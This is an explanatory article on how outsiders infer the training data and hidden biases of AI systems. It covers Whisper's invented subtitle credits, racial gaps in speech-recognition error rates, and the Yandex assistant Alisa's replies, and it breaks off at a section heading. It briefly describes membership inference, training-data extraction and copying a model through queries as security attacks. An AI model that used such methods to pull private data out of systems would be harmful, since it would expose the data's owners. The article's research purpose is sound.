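# Inferring the training data and hidden biases of AI systems from their behaviour

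## What can an outsider see of an AI system, and what has to be inferred?

Users of Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, found that it transcribes complete silence as a subtitle credit, such as "Translation by Nancy Qunqar" in Arabic or a credit for the broadcaster ZDF in German. *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) collects these cases and includes one user's explanation that Whisper learned from subtitled videos in which the credits often run over a silent ending.

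That explanation is an inference from behaviour to training data, made without access to OpenAI's files. Modern AI systems get most of their abilities from training data, which is the text, sound or images that developers use to adjust them. The companies behind the leading systems publish little about what the data contain, so copyright holders, regulators, academics and curious users work from the outside, by sending inputs and studying the outputs. They use much the same methods to look for unannounced and perhaps unintended biases.

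A finding of this kind can contain up to three separate claims: that the system behaves in a certain way, that training caused the behaviour, and that a particular body of training data caused it. Anyone with a silent recording can confirm the behaviour in a minute. The claim about subtitles is harder to establish, because a system's output depends on more than its training data.

### Levels of access

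With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. Anyone with a chatbot account has this. Grey-box access also shows the probabilities that the model gives to words or labels. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then picking one, and a tester with black-box access sees only the token it picks. Full, or white-box, access also lets the tester see the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activity as it runs, and train it further.

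*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) puts access to source code, documentation, deployment details and training data in a separate category, called "outside-the-box" access. The separation matters because a company can publish a model's weights while keeping the training data secret, and the weights contain no readable list of what the model was trained on.

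Papers define "black-box" and "grey-box" access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts token probabilities, some internal activity and the ability to fine-tune as grey-box. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) calls token probabilities black-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for server logs, system prompts and document stores. So two "black-box" results may rest on quite different amounts of information.

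Suppose a model answers "yes" with a probability of 1%. A tester who can see probabilities can read that from a single query, while one who can't has to repeat the query around 10,000 times and count the answers to estimate it to within 0.2 percentage points. Most testers can't see probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface, return any. Those endpoints return them for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. This is enough for a yes-or-no question, and *Auditing the Judge* (2026) found that using only the top 20 probabilities barely changed its results. It is less useful for finding the model's probability for each word of an obscure document, because many of those words may not be on the list.

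Companies have a reason to withhold probabilities. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and architecture. Even professional evaluators often get only black-box access, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) they get it at the developer's discretion.

### What happens to a spoken question

The thing at the other end of the query is usually several programs. Suppose someone asks a voice assistant for the latest news about a strike. In a typical design the question passes through these steps:

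1. A turn detector listens for the speaker to stop and passes the recording on. It is often a small trained model.
2. A speech recogniser turns the sound into text. It learned to do so from recordings paired with transcripts.
3. A router decides which program should answer. Amazon says that its Alexa+ assistant matches each request to one of several language models, including its own Nova and Anthropic's Claude. The user does not see which one replied.
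4. For some requests the assistant has a scripted reply. People wrote it, and no training data lie behind it.
5. Otherwise a language model composes an answer. The model learned from data, but it also reads a system prompt, standing instructions that the operator wrote, and the conversation so far.
6. For news, the assistant may use retrieval, which means looking up documents at the moment of answering. Alexa+ draws on the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 other outlets. A sentence from Reuters can turn up in the answer without the model ever having trained on it.
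7. A filter may check the question or the answer. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, suggests policy checks before the language model responds, and speech only once the answer has approval. A filter can be a list of forbidden words or another trained model.
8. A speech synthesiser reads the answer aloud in a voice that it learned from recordings.

Alexa's response to marriage proposals shows how much it can matter which part of a system an outsider credits for a behaviour. More than a million people had proposed to Alexa by 2017, and it turned them down with jokes. *Amazon Rethinks Alexa for the LLM Era* quotes Daniel Rausch, the Amazon vice-president in charge, as saying that a team of comedy writers had filled a database with replies. An outsider studying Alexa's sense of humour in 2017 would therefore have been learning about those writers. Alexa now runs on more than 70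 models and still declines with a joke, but the same questions today would show the effects of training, the system prompt, or both, since Amazon says it tunes each model to keep the old personality.

All eight steps look like one to an auditor with black-box access. Casper and colleagues stress that such an auditor cannot test a filter separately from the model behind it, and may not know the filter exists. Newer assistants also merge several steps into a single model that takes in and produces sound, with no transcript in between.

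### What training leaves behind

The learned parts are trained in stages, and a behaviour can enter at any of them. Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data, the code and the intermediate versions. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text, sound or images collected in bulk. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). Next came 100 billion tokens of "midtraining", on text chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The term has no standard definition and covers whatever falls between the main stages, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025).

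Post-training is the later work that shapes how a model answers. The Olmo developers first used written examples, many of them synthetic, then pairs of better and worse answers, then automatic rewards. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a total of 45 billion tokens for this stage, less than 1% of the pretraining figure. Post-training still strongly affects how the model addresses people, so a political lean in a chatbot need not come from the web text that makes up most of its data. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) follows biases through the pretraining, midtraining and post-training of an earlier Olmo generation, which is possible only because the developers saved and released intermediate versions. Outsiders can't trace biases this way in a closed model, because they see only the end product.

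Some training data survive in the model in recoverable form. Memorisation is a model's storing of particular training data so that someone can recover them from it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, work with the probability that a model gives to a whole passage, which is the product of its probabilities for each token given the prompt and the tokens before it:

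P(passage | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as a passage gets longer. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, it will produce the whole passage about one time in 200. If each probability is 0.99, it will do so about three times in five. Ordinary prose is full of words that nobody could guess with that confidence, so a high probability for a long passage suggests that the model has stored the text.

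Extraction is a narrower term that means getting the model to output memorised text word for word or nearly so. A model can hold a passage that no prompt brings out reliably, so Cooper and colleagues do not treat a failed extraction as evidence that the text was absent from training. Models also learn a good deal from text without memorising it, and a model might know a novel's plot without being able to recite a line of it. *FictionalQA* (2025) notes that models very often pick up facts and styles from documents they cannot reproduce verbatim.

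### What outsiders want to know

"Bias" has several meanings in this field, and each calls for a different kind of test. It can mean unequal error rates. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran one version of Whisper on 20 clips in each of 58 languages and counted wrong characters. The error rate was 0.01 for Spanish, Italian and Dutch and above 1.4 for Amharic, Khmer and Somali (it can exceed 1 because invented characters also count as errors). Bias can also mean unequal treatment, as when a system rates the same job application differently under two names. Testers look for this with a paired test, in which they send two inputs that differ in one feature, such as a name or an accent, and compare the outputs. Finally, bias can mean a political or cultural slant in what the system says or leaves out.

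Measuring error rates requires correct answers to compare with, such as transcripts when testing speech recognition. A paired test doesn't need them, because it compares the system's responses to two inputs that differ in only one detail. Measuring political slant requires a reference point, and people disagree about where that should be. An answer that sounds left-wing in Texas may sound conservative in Stockholm.

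Bias is only part of what people try to infer. The usual targets are:

- whether one item, such as a book or a recording, was in the training data, a question that researchers call membership inference;
- what the data consist of overall, for instance which languages and sources and in what proportions;
- whether the model descends from another model, either by further training or by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another;
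- whether the system has a given bias;
- what caused that bias.

Security researchers study several of these as attacks. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) group membership inference with extraction as ways of getting from a model to its data, and put copying a model through queries in a separate category. They add that a successful copy can help an attacker recover training data.

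An outsider can in principle find out whether a system has a bias by testing it enough, because a bias is part of how the system behaves now. The other targets on the list are facts about the system's past, which an outsider can only infer from the traces they leave in its behaviour.

### Working backwards

An outsider who wants to know what data and design choices went into a system has to work backwards from its behaviour, which mathematicians call an inverse problem. Quite different data and design choices can produce the same behaviour.

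Whisper can invent text when the audio is silent, and a recogniser with the same fault may have acquired it in at least two ways. If it writes "thank you for watching" over silence, it may have learned to do so from subtitled video or from Whisper. Zolkepli traces the fault to Whisper's design, in which the part that writes the text is itself a language model and produces fluent text even when the sound gives it little information. The choice of phrase comes from the training data. Several later recognisers were trained on Whisper's transcripts after their developers had filtered out the invented sentences. Zolkepli argues that these recognisers inherit the fault even though no example of it remains in their training sets.

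A design choice can also look like an effect of the training data. Zolkepli trained one model on a mix of mostly speechless clips, and it invented text on every silent clip and every music clip. The cause was the learning rate, the size of the adjustment that training makes at each step, although the mix had seemed to be at fault. At a fifth of the rate, the same mix trained normally. Someone with only the finished model could not have found this out.

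Architecture can be just as hard to infer from behaviour. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech models that take in sound directly with systems that chain a speech recogniser to a language model. One of the direct models, Ultravox, was nearly indistinguishable from its matching chain, but another, Qwen2-Audio, behaved quite differently.

Texts can also reach models indirectly. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, observe that publishing a text influences other texts, which a model may then train on. If a model can describe a novel's plot, it could have learned the plot from the novel or from its reviews.

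The direct way to settle a question about causes is to change one part of the training and train again. Zolkepli did this with 33 pairs of models. The two models in each pair had the same settings, but one also trained on 22,845 clips in which a synthetic voice speaks the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. In 31 of the pairs, the model trained on the extra clips wrote words for a smaller share of real recordings without speech, which is good evidence that the clips caused the reduction. The experiment required the weights, the data and 66 training runs, and outsiders to a commercial system have none of these.

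### How much an observation proves

Outsiders are left with weighing evidence. An observation supports a hypothesis only so far as it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(observation | hypothesis true) / P(observation | hypothesis false)

A ratio of 1 means that the observation is worthless as evidence, however striking it looks. Cooper and colleagues give an intentionally extreme example. They asked a model to repeat passages word for word, 3,000 from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere, and it repeated both sets equally often. Perfect recitation of a training text under that prompt is therefore no evidence of memorisation. The ZDF credit is much stronger evidence that a recogniser learned from subtitles, directly or at second hand, because one that had not would be very unlikely to produce it. It is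 weak evidence that one particular ZDF programme was in the data, because many others carry the same credit.

Most tests that outsiders use produce a score and give a positive result above some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of true cases that the test catches. The false positive rate is how often the test gives a positive result when the true answer is no. Measuring the false positive rate requires cases where the answer is known to be no. Zhang and colleagues argue that, for membership tests on commercial models, nobody can get a sound estimate of this rate in the usual way.

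Papers often report a single figure, the AUC, which is the chance that the test scores a random true case above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The AUC can mislead because it averages over every possible threshold. Suppose one test scores 10% of the false cases above all the true ones and the other 90% below them. Its AUC is 0.9, but any threshold that catches a true case also flags at least 10% of the false ones. Suppose a second test scores 10% of the true cases above everything else and cannot tell the rest from false ones. Its AUC is only 0.55, but with a high enough threshold, every case it flags is true. The second test is far more useful for accusing a company of using a particular book.

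A tester who knows a test's false positive rate also needs the base rate, the share of candidates that are true cases, to judge how far to trust a positive result. For example, a tester might run a test that catches 90% of true cases and has a 5% false positive rate on 10,000 documents, of which 100 (1%) were in the training data. The test would correctly flag 90 of those 100 and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900, so about 15% of its 585 positive results would be right. If half of the documents had been in the training data, the same test would give 4,500 correct positives and 250 false ones, and about 95% of its positive results would be right.

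| Share of candidates that are true cases | Correct yeses | False yeses | Share of yeses that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

The likelihood ratio of a yes is 18 in both rows (0.90 divided by 0.05). For a yes to be right 95% of the time at the 1% base rate, the test would need a false positive rate of about one in 2,000. Outsiders seldom know the base rate. If a model learned from much of the public web, the base rate may be high for a famous web page and very low for a private letter, so the same score can justify quite different conclusions about the two.

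## What do a speech recogniser's mistakes reveal about the recordings it learned from?

Marking a speech recogniser's work is much like marking a dictation. A person listens to the recording, writes down what the speaker said, and compares this reference transcript with the machine's version. The usual score is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Here S is the number of words the recogniser replaced, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words in the reference transcript. Suppose a speaker says "she was going to test the new car on Monday", which is ten words, and the recogniser writes "she was going to tess the car on the Monday". It has replaced "test", left out "new" and added "the", so its word error rate is 3/10, or 30%. The rate can go above 100% if the recogniser adds enough words.

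When a recogniser is scored, every error counts the same, however little it matters. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) point out in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* that a recogniser loses marks for transcribing "on the on the rise" as "on the rise".

Outsiders have drawn conclusions about training data from two patterns in speech recognisers' errors. Recognisers make more mistakes with some groups of speakers than with others, and some output sentences that nobody spoke. The invented sentences are much better evidence about the data than the differences between groups.

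### Five commercial recognisers in 2020

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 2,141 snippets from each group, matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. All five systems made more errors on Black speakers, and the gap was smallest for Microsoft (27% against 15%) and largest for Apple (45% against 23%). If we count a transcript as useless when at least half its words are wrong, 23% of the transcripts of Black speakers were useless, compared with 1.6% of those of white speakers.

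Those figures are out of date, but the study's method of looking for a cause is still useful. Recognisers of that period generally had two trained parts. An acoustic model, trained on recordings, worked out which words the sound might contain, and a language model, trained on text, favoured the candidates that made a likely sentence. Tracing errors back to the training data requires knowing which part failed, because a weak acoustic model suggests a problem in the recordings, while a weak language model suggests one in the text.

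Koenecke and colleagues could not inspect the recognisers' acoustic or language models, so they tested the language models indirectly. They roughly reconstructed each recogniser's vocabulary by collecting every word it had written in the study. Google's list covered 98.7% of the words that Black speakers used and 98.6% of those that white speakers used, so missing vocabulary could not explain the gap in error rates. They then ran three public language models over the human transcripts and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible next words at each point. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 45 on the Black speakers' transcripts and 55 on the white speakers'. If the commercial language models behaved similarly, the Black speakers' sentences should have been slightly easier to transcribe.

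A final comparison used 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. The error rates were again about twice as high for the Black speakers. Since the words were identical, the difference must have come from the sound.

Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models were at fault, and that the likely cause was too little audio from Black speakers in the training data. They did not test whether the training data was the cause. The sound of a recording also depends on more than the speaker's pronunciation. The white speakers came from California and the Black speakers from the eastern United States, and different teams had recorded the two groups.

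### Later tests

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of region by using only speakers who lived in the Pacific Northwest. The recordings were of consistent quality, and everyone read words from a list in the same short sentence. Four commercial systems made more errors on average for African American, Chicano and Yakama speakers than for white speakers, but IBM's had a 21% error rate for both African American and white speakers.

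The study has only 16 speakers, four from each group, and its tests date from 2022. Its evidence that particular vowels cause errors, such as the one that distinguishes "caught" from "cot", is also weak. Apple's system made 1,854 errors on the African American speakers' recordings, and only 13 of them coincided with any of the three features for which the study gives counts.

Conversation in a patient's home is a harder test. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, recorded nurses' visits in New York and measured accuracy on ten patients, five Black and five white. Two Amazon systems were markedly less accurate for the Black patients. Whisper had no significant gap, but it got about three quarters of the words wrong for both groups, which left little room for a difference. Some of Amazon's errors came from the software that works out who is speaking, which often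 attributed a patient's correctly transcribed words to the nurse when the utterance was short. Larger tests of this kind are scarce. Alabbad and Alhoshan (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, reviewed 19 studies of systems that combine speech recognition with language models and found that few had tested equity systematically.

The most useful recent comparison by race is *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine openly available models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. In all nine, Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group. Five of the models write their transcripts with a large language model already trained on text, and their racial gaps were not consistently wider than those of the other four. This fits the earlier finding that the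 gap comes mainly from how recognisers process sound.

| Study | Speech | System | Error rate, Black speakers | Error rate, white speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koenecke and colleagues | Interviews | Average of five | 35% | 19% |
| Koenecke and colleagues | Identical short phrases | Average of five | 19% | 10% |
| Scott and colleagues | Word lists | Average of four | 20% | 15% |
| Zolnoori and colleagues | Nurses' visits | Amazon, general version (median) | 50% | 33% |
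| Zolnoori and colleagues | Nurses' visits | Whisper large-v3 (median) | 75% | 72% |
| Ginjala and colleagues | Identical read sentences | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Ginjala and colleagues | Identical read sentences | Whisper large-v3 | 10.3% | 9.4% |

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a Chinese model, was the most accurate of the nine for Black speakers, but it also had the largest relative gap between Black and white speakers because it made so few errors for the latter. So whether the disparity has shrunk since 2020 depends partly on whether one subtracts the error rates or divides them.

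### Is the training data to blame?

The usual explanation, which some evidence supports, is that the systems learned from too few recordings of people who speak African American English. In the 2020 study, the Black speakers from Rochester, New York, used few features of the dialect, and the median error rate for their snippets was 20%, close to the 15% and 18% at the two Californian sites. In Princeville, North Carolina, where speakers used about four times as many dialect features per word, the median was 38%. So if the training data lacked something, it was probably speech in the dialect rather than Black voices as such.

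But the Princeville interviews were also the only ones in that study on cassette tape. When Li and colleagues ran Whisper on the Princeville tapes, its error rate was 56%. The rate fell to 29% on 316 utterances by Black residents of the same town in a documentary film with professional sound, not far above the 25% to 27% they found for two sites in Georgia. People may speak more carefully to a film crew, so recording quality may not account for the whole drop. It also can't explain the whole racial gap, because the Washington interviews in the 2020 study were digital recordings and their median error rate was still 31%.

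Speaking style affects the size of the gap too. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 recognised different accents. Even some of the latest systems had gaps between mainstream American English and the worst-served accent of about 10 percentage points when people read simple sentences and about 20 points when they spoke freely. Gaps also appear in word lists and read sentences, so casual speech cannot be the only cause.

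Grammar also affects recognition errors. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, tested five systems on 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. They examined dropped final consonants, as in "tes'" for "test", and dropped verbs, as in "she happy". A dropped consonant mostly caused errors in the word itself, while a dropped verb had a larger effect on the error rate of the whole utterance. Larger or better-trained versions of the same models made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce either effect.

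Koenecke and colleagues had seen a hint of this. GPT-2 predicted "he a pastor" less well than "he's a pastor" (a perplexity of 305 against 67), even though it predicted the Black speakers' transcripts better on average. If a speaker says "she happy" and a recogniser writes "she is happy", the extra word counts as an error. A preference learned from text could lead the recogniser to add it.

Model design can produce unequal error rates that look like a shortage of data. Ginjala and colleagues tested three sizes of Whisper on Indian-accented English:

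| Whisper version | Word error rate | Replaced words | Added words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 17.6% | 12.9% | 3.2% |
| Medium | 13.2% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| Large-v3 | 19.0% | 8.3% | 9.6% |

The largest model had the highest error total on Indian English because it added so many words that nobody had said, often by repeating a phrase over and over. It mistook the fewest words for other words, so the total alone could wrongly suggest that it had learned from less Indian English than the other models. Ginjala and colleagues also found that models which compress the audio heavily before turning it into text tend to have wider accent gaps, though these models differ in their training data too.

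The choice of test recordings matters at least as much. Wav2Vec2-large, an older model, finished its training on 960 hours of audiobooks from the LibriSpeech collection. Ginjala and colleagues measured an error rate of 1.8% on other LibriSpeech recordings and 32% on the sentences that Americans had read into mobile devices. An outsider who guessed from those two rates that the model had learned from audiobooks would have been right. But because error rates depend so much on the recordings, a gap between two groups of speakers may come from the microphones or settings used to record them.

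Developers' choice of test sets could also cause a gap. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 English evaluations in the technical reports of the systems they studied, and only 12 considered accent diversity at all. A company that tests each new model mainly on mainstream American speech may not notice when it gets worse for other speakers. On one set of sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, Meta's MMS had an error rate 65 percentage points higher than the Whisper version released before it.

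Over the four years, the gap shrank significantly on only two of the eight test sets. Metzger and colleagues measured it against the worst accent in each set, which makes it look larger than a comparison of averages would, especially in a set with 22 varieties of English.

### What retraining shows

To test the training-data explanation directly, researchers could train two otherwise identical copies of a recogniser, one with extra recordings of African American English and the other with the same amount of extra speech of other kinds, since more data of any kind may help. They would then test both copies on new speakers and different microphones. If the error gap shrank only for the first copy, a shortage of African American English in the training data would be a good explanation for it.

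Published experiments answer this question only in part. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) used a dialect classifier to select African American English audio and trained an existing recogniser further on it. The error rate for the dialect fell by 7.7% and the disparity by 38.9%, both in relative terms. More audio in the dialect evidently helps, although most of the disparity remained.

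Li and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they trained Whisper further on interviews from the collection that includes the Princeville tapes. The average error rate fell from 34% to 27% on other utterances from the collection but rose from 29% to 82% on the documentary about Princeville. Much of what the model learned apparently applied to those interviews but not to the dialect in general. The experiment is also a poor test of the acoustic explanation, because Li and colleagues retrained only the part of Whisper that writes text, not the part that processes sound.

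Balanced data do not guarantee equal results either. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2023 study of Irish in which a recogniser trained on a balanced mix of dialects still performed better on some than others. Scarce data are therefore probably one of several causes of the racial gap. One would expect an unequal error rate if data were scarce, but also if the microphones were poor, the design was faulty or the developers had tested on too few accents. As evidence of scarce data, an unequal error rate therefore has only a modest likelihood ratio, in the previous section's terms.

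### Sentences that nobody spoke

Text that a recogniser invents can be a much more specific clue to its training data. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. If some of those transcripts were subtitle files, as Whisper's users suspect, training would have paired silence or music with the thank-yous, requests to subscribe and credits at the end of videos.

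Whisper processes audio in 30-second chunks and predicts each word from the sound and the words it has already written. When a chunk contains no speech, the sound gives little information about which words to predict, so the most probable text may be whatever accompanied similar chunks in training.

Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, measured how often Whisper writes text for audio that contains no speech. They assembled 301,317 files of sounds such as street noise, animals and machines, as well as silence, using the files' labels to exclude anything with speech, singing or music. With the language set to English and random choice of words switched off, Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 121,378 of the files, or 40.3%.

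The most frequent inventions included these, with each percentage being a share of the invented outputs and not of all the files:

| Invented text | Share of invented outputs |
|---|---|
| "thank you" | 24.76% |
| "thanks for watching" | 10.32% |
| "so" | 3.80% |
| "thank you for watching" | 2.58% |
| "i m not sure what i m doing here" | 0.54% |
| "meow" | 0.48% |
| "subtitles by the amara org community" | 0.46% |

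"Thanks for watching" appeared in the transcripts of about 4% of all the files. Some entries on the list are reasonable, such as "meow" for the sound of a cat.

The invented text depended little on what the recording contained. When Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 of the files to various lengths, less than a third of the invented outputs at any length matched Whisper's output for the original file. Whisper produced invented text for 12% of the ten-second versions and 62% of the thirty-second ones, so an outsider learns very little from a single silent clip that produces no text.

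### What a subtitle credit proves

"Thank you" is poor evidence about the training data, because people say it in films, meetings and phone calls. "Thanks for watching" suggests video, but a presenter may have said it aloud, so it could come from an ordinary transcript. "Subtitles by the Amara.org community" is stronger evidence, because it is a written credit from a video subtitling platform and people hardly ever say it aloud. A model that produces it has almost certainly learned from subtitle files, or from the output of another model that did.

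Barański and colleagues provide a rough measure of how unlikely the Amara credit is to appear by chance. They scored the invented texts with a simple language model built from English Wikipedia, which gave the credit a probability nearly 10²² times lower than that of "thank you". Part of the difference is due to length, since any particular six-word phrase is rare. For the same reason, longer and more specific phrases are better evidence.

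Some credits in other languages are more specific. The Arabic one that Healy collected names a translator, Nancy Qunqar. The full German credit, "Untertitelung des ZDF für funk, 2017", names a broadcaster, its online service for young people and a year, which points to subtitles from 2017 or later for web videos. A Romanian user got a request to like and subscribe, which identifies a type of video but no particular source.

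These phrases do not show how much of the training data came from subtitles. Barański and colleagues made Whisper choose the most probable word at every step, so it could produce the same phrase every time even if that phrase was only slightly more probable than the alternatives. The 0.46% for Amara is a share of the inventions and cannot be used to estimate Amara's share of the training data.

Even if a speech recogniser learned from subtitles, it is a further inference that they came from YouTube. The GDELT Project, which monitors world news, made that inference in *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models*, after running Whisper on a 2011 Ethiopian television news broadcast. The first large version filled much of the transcript with requests to subscribe to "my channel", and large-v3 still added similar endings. The broadcast was in Amharic and contained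 no such requests, so the phrases must have come from the model. GDELT's conclusion that OpenAI used YouTube is plausible, but other video sites also have channels and subscribers. OpenAI describes the data as audio from the internet, which is consistent with YouTube but does not name it.

### Do newer recognisers still do this?

Silence affects some newer models much less. Ginjala and colleagues inserted silence into speech recordings, adding between 25% and 75% to their length. The error rates of Qwen3-ASR and Nvidia's Canary-Qwen hardly changed, while those of Whisper and IBM's Granite Speech rose steadily as the silence got longer. With the shortest silences, the small version of Whisper had more than four times its original error rate for African-accented English, but almost the same rate as before for Canadian speakers. A pause in the recording can therefore widen an accent gap that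 an outsider might attribute to a shortage of African speech in the training data.

Ginjala and colleagues counted errors but did not look for subtitle credits, so their results don't show whether the newer models ever produce them. Zolkepli argues that recognisers can inherit this fault from Whisper's transcripts, which is a reason to keep checking for it.

A recogniser that never writes a credit may still have learned from subtitles, because an operator can remove the credits without retraining the model. Barański and colleagues added noises to recordings of speech and found signs of invented text in about 21% of Whisper's transcripts. When they first used a separate program to cut out the parts without speech, the figure fell to 0.2%. Deleting repeated passages and a list of known phrases from the finished transcripts brought it to zero. Someone testing either version from outside would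 see hardly any credits, although the model and its training data had not changed.

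## Do an assistant's answers reveal the culture it comes from?

In September 2017, a screenshot of two voice assistants' replies to "I feel sad" spread across the Russian-speaking internet. Google Assistant answered in English, "I wish I had arms so I could give you a hug." Alisa (Alice in English), an assistant from the Russian search company Yandex, answered that no one said life was about having fun.

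In *The Quantified Heart*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, Aronson and Duportail (2018) attributed the difference between the two replies to two emotional cultures rather than "a mere quirk in the data". They connected Google's reply with what the sociologist Eva Illouz calls emotional capitalism, in which people manage their feelings rationally, as an investment in their own happiness. They connected Alisa's with what the sociologist Julia Lerner calls emotional socialism, in which people see suffering as unavoidable and admire those who bear it.

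The people who built the assistants have said a fair amount about where the replies came from, so we don't have to assume that Alisa's gloom is a trace of the text it learned from, as Whisper's subtitle credits are.

### Who wrote the two replies?

Google's reply came from writers. *Three women are the wits behind Google Assistant's personality* (Chayes, 2018) describes a team in Manhattan that supplied tens of thousands of responses and worked on every joke and pick-me-up. Judith Shulevitz got the same line about a hug after telling the Assistant "I'm lonely", and in an essay that Pocket republished she calls it one of many programmed responses. She also quotes the writing team's supervisor, Emma Coats, as saying that the main rule for the Assistant's dialogue was to speak like a person but never pretend to be one. "I wish I had arms" follows that rule closely, since it offers sympathy while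 making clear that the Assistant is software.

Yandex's staff gave accounts of Alisa that are hard to reconcile. Ilya Subbotin, the product manager, confirmed to Aronson and Duportail that his team had written the line about life and fun in advance. He said Russians would appreciate irony and some dark humour, so Alisa "couldn't be too sweet". But in December 2017 Misha Bilenko, Yandex's head of machine intelligence research, discussed nearly the same reply with MIT Technology Review, in an article that presents Alisa as less scripted than Siri or Alexa. According to the article, Alisa had learned from conversations on the web, news stories and a little Russian literature. Bilenko did say that Yandex had hand-coded some answers to stop Alisa being too inappropriate. Global Voices' *Russians Are Receiving Some Uncanny Answers From Alisa* reports that when Yandex showed the app to Vladimir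 Putin that September, the company's chief technology officer said nobody had programmed the answers in advance.

Alisa's design may explain the conflict. Yandex added a neural network for "chit-chat" some time after releasing a test version in May 2017. A summary of the system by 54origins, *how alice works*, says this network compares the conversation so far with a set of candidate replies and picks the one that fits best. People wrote all the candidates, which could include both lines by Yandex's staff and lines from the web.

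That is a guess, but Subbotin's account deserves more weight than the others on this line because he was asked about it directly and his answer went against the company's marketing. Yandex (2017) had launched Alisa as an assistant "not restricted to a set of predefined scenarios".

Aronson and Duportail were therefore partly right. The reply does reflect Russian culture, or at least a Moscow company's view of what its customers would find funny. Yandex planned other parts of the character just as deliberately. In *The Yandex Chatbot* (2017), Bilenko told Chatbots Magazine that the company chose the name after surveying users about the traits they associated with various names, and hired the actress who had voiced the artificial assistant in the Russian version of the film *Her*. An outsider can't infer from any of this what text Alisa learned from.

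### Answers that nobody planned

Other replies probably did come from that text. In October 2017 the artist and activist Daria Chermoshanskaya asked Alisa whether a husband may hit his wife. "Of course," it replied, and added that a beaten wife should be patient, love her husband and feed him. Alisa also expressed approval of Stalin's repressions, according to EWDN's *After praising stalinism, Yandex's AI assistant takes on Putin*. Yandex conceded that Alisa had offended some users and said it would keep filtering the replies. Six months later, Aronson and Duportail asked Alisa the same question about hitting, and it replied, "He can, although he shouldn't".

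They link these answers to a Russian law that had decriminalised some kinds of domestic violence. But someone could also have used screenshots to argue that Alisa was a liberal. Global Voices collected several from its first weeks. Asked when Putin would leave office, Alisa replied "Never, obviously". Its answers were positive about America and neutral about Russia. When asked whether Russia would be free, a reference to an opposition slogan, it said it wanted "to believe so".

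In August 2018 users asked Alisa why Putin lies, and Meduza's *A Russian-speaking virtual assistant briefly rips into Vladimir Putin* (2018) quotes the reply: "he knows no other way". The question presupposes that Putin lies. A program that looks for the best-fitting reply will tend to find one by someone who assumed the same, and any large sample of the Russian internet includes text by such people. On 6 August Alisa suddenly stopped answering questions about Putin and suggested talking about something else. A tester who started that day would have met a much more cautious assistant, but we can't learn anything new about its training text from a new block on one subject.

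The viral screenshot is also weak evidence because people chose to share it. Thousands of Russians were trying Alisa, which could give different answers to the same question. If only one in a hundred replies to "I feel sad" had been gloomy, a thousand attempts would still have produced about ten gloomy replies, and people would have been more likely to post those. Bilenko's remark that users were "quite likely" to get this reply is better evidence of Alisa's usual behaviour. The comparison with Google also varied the company, language and writers together, so it could not isolate the effect of any one of them.

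Alisa no longer works this way. Yandex (2024) moved the whole assistant to a large language model, YandexGPT 3, and said the share of queries it could handle had risen from 60% to 95%. Researchers have looked for cultural leanings in assistants of this kind using more systematic evidence than screenshots.

### Placing a model on a map of countries

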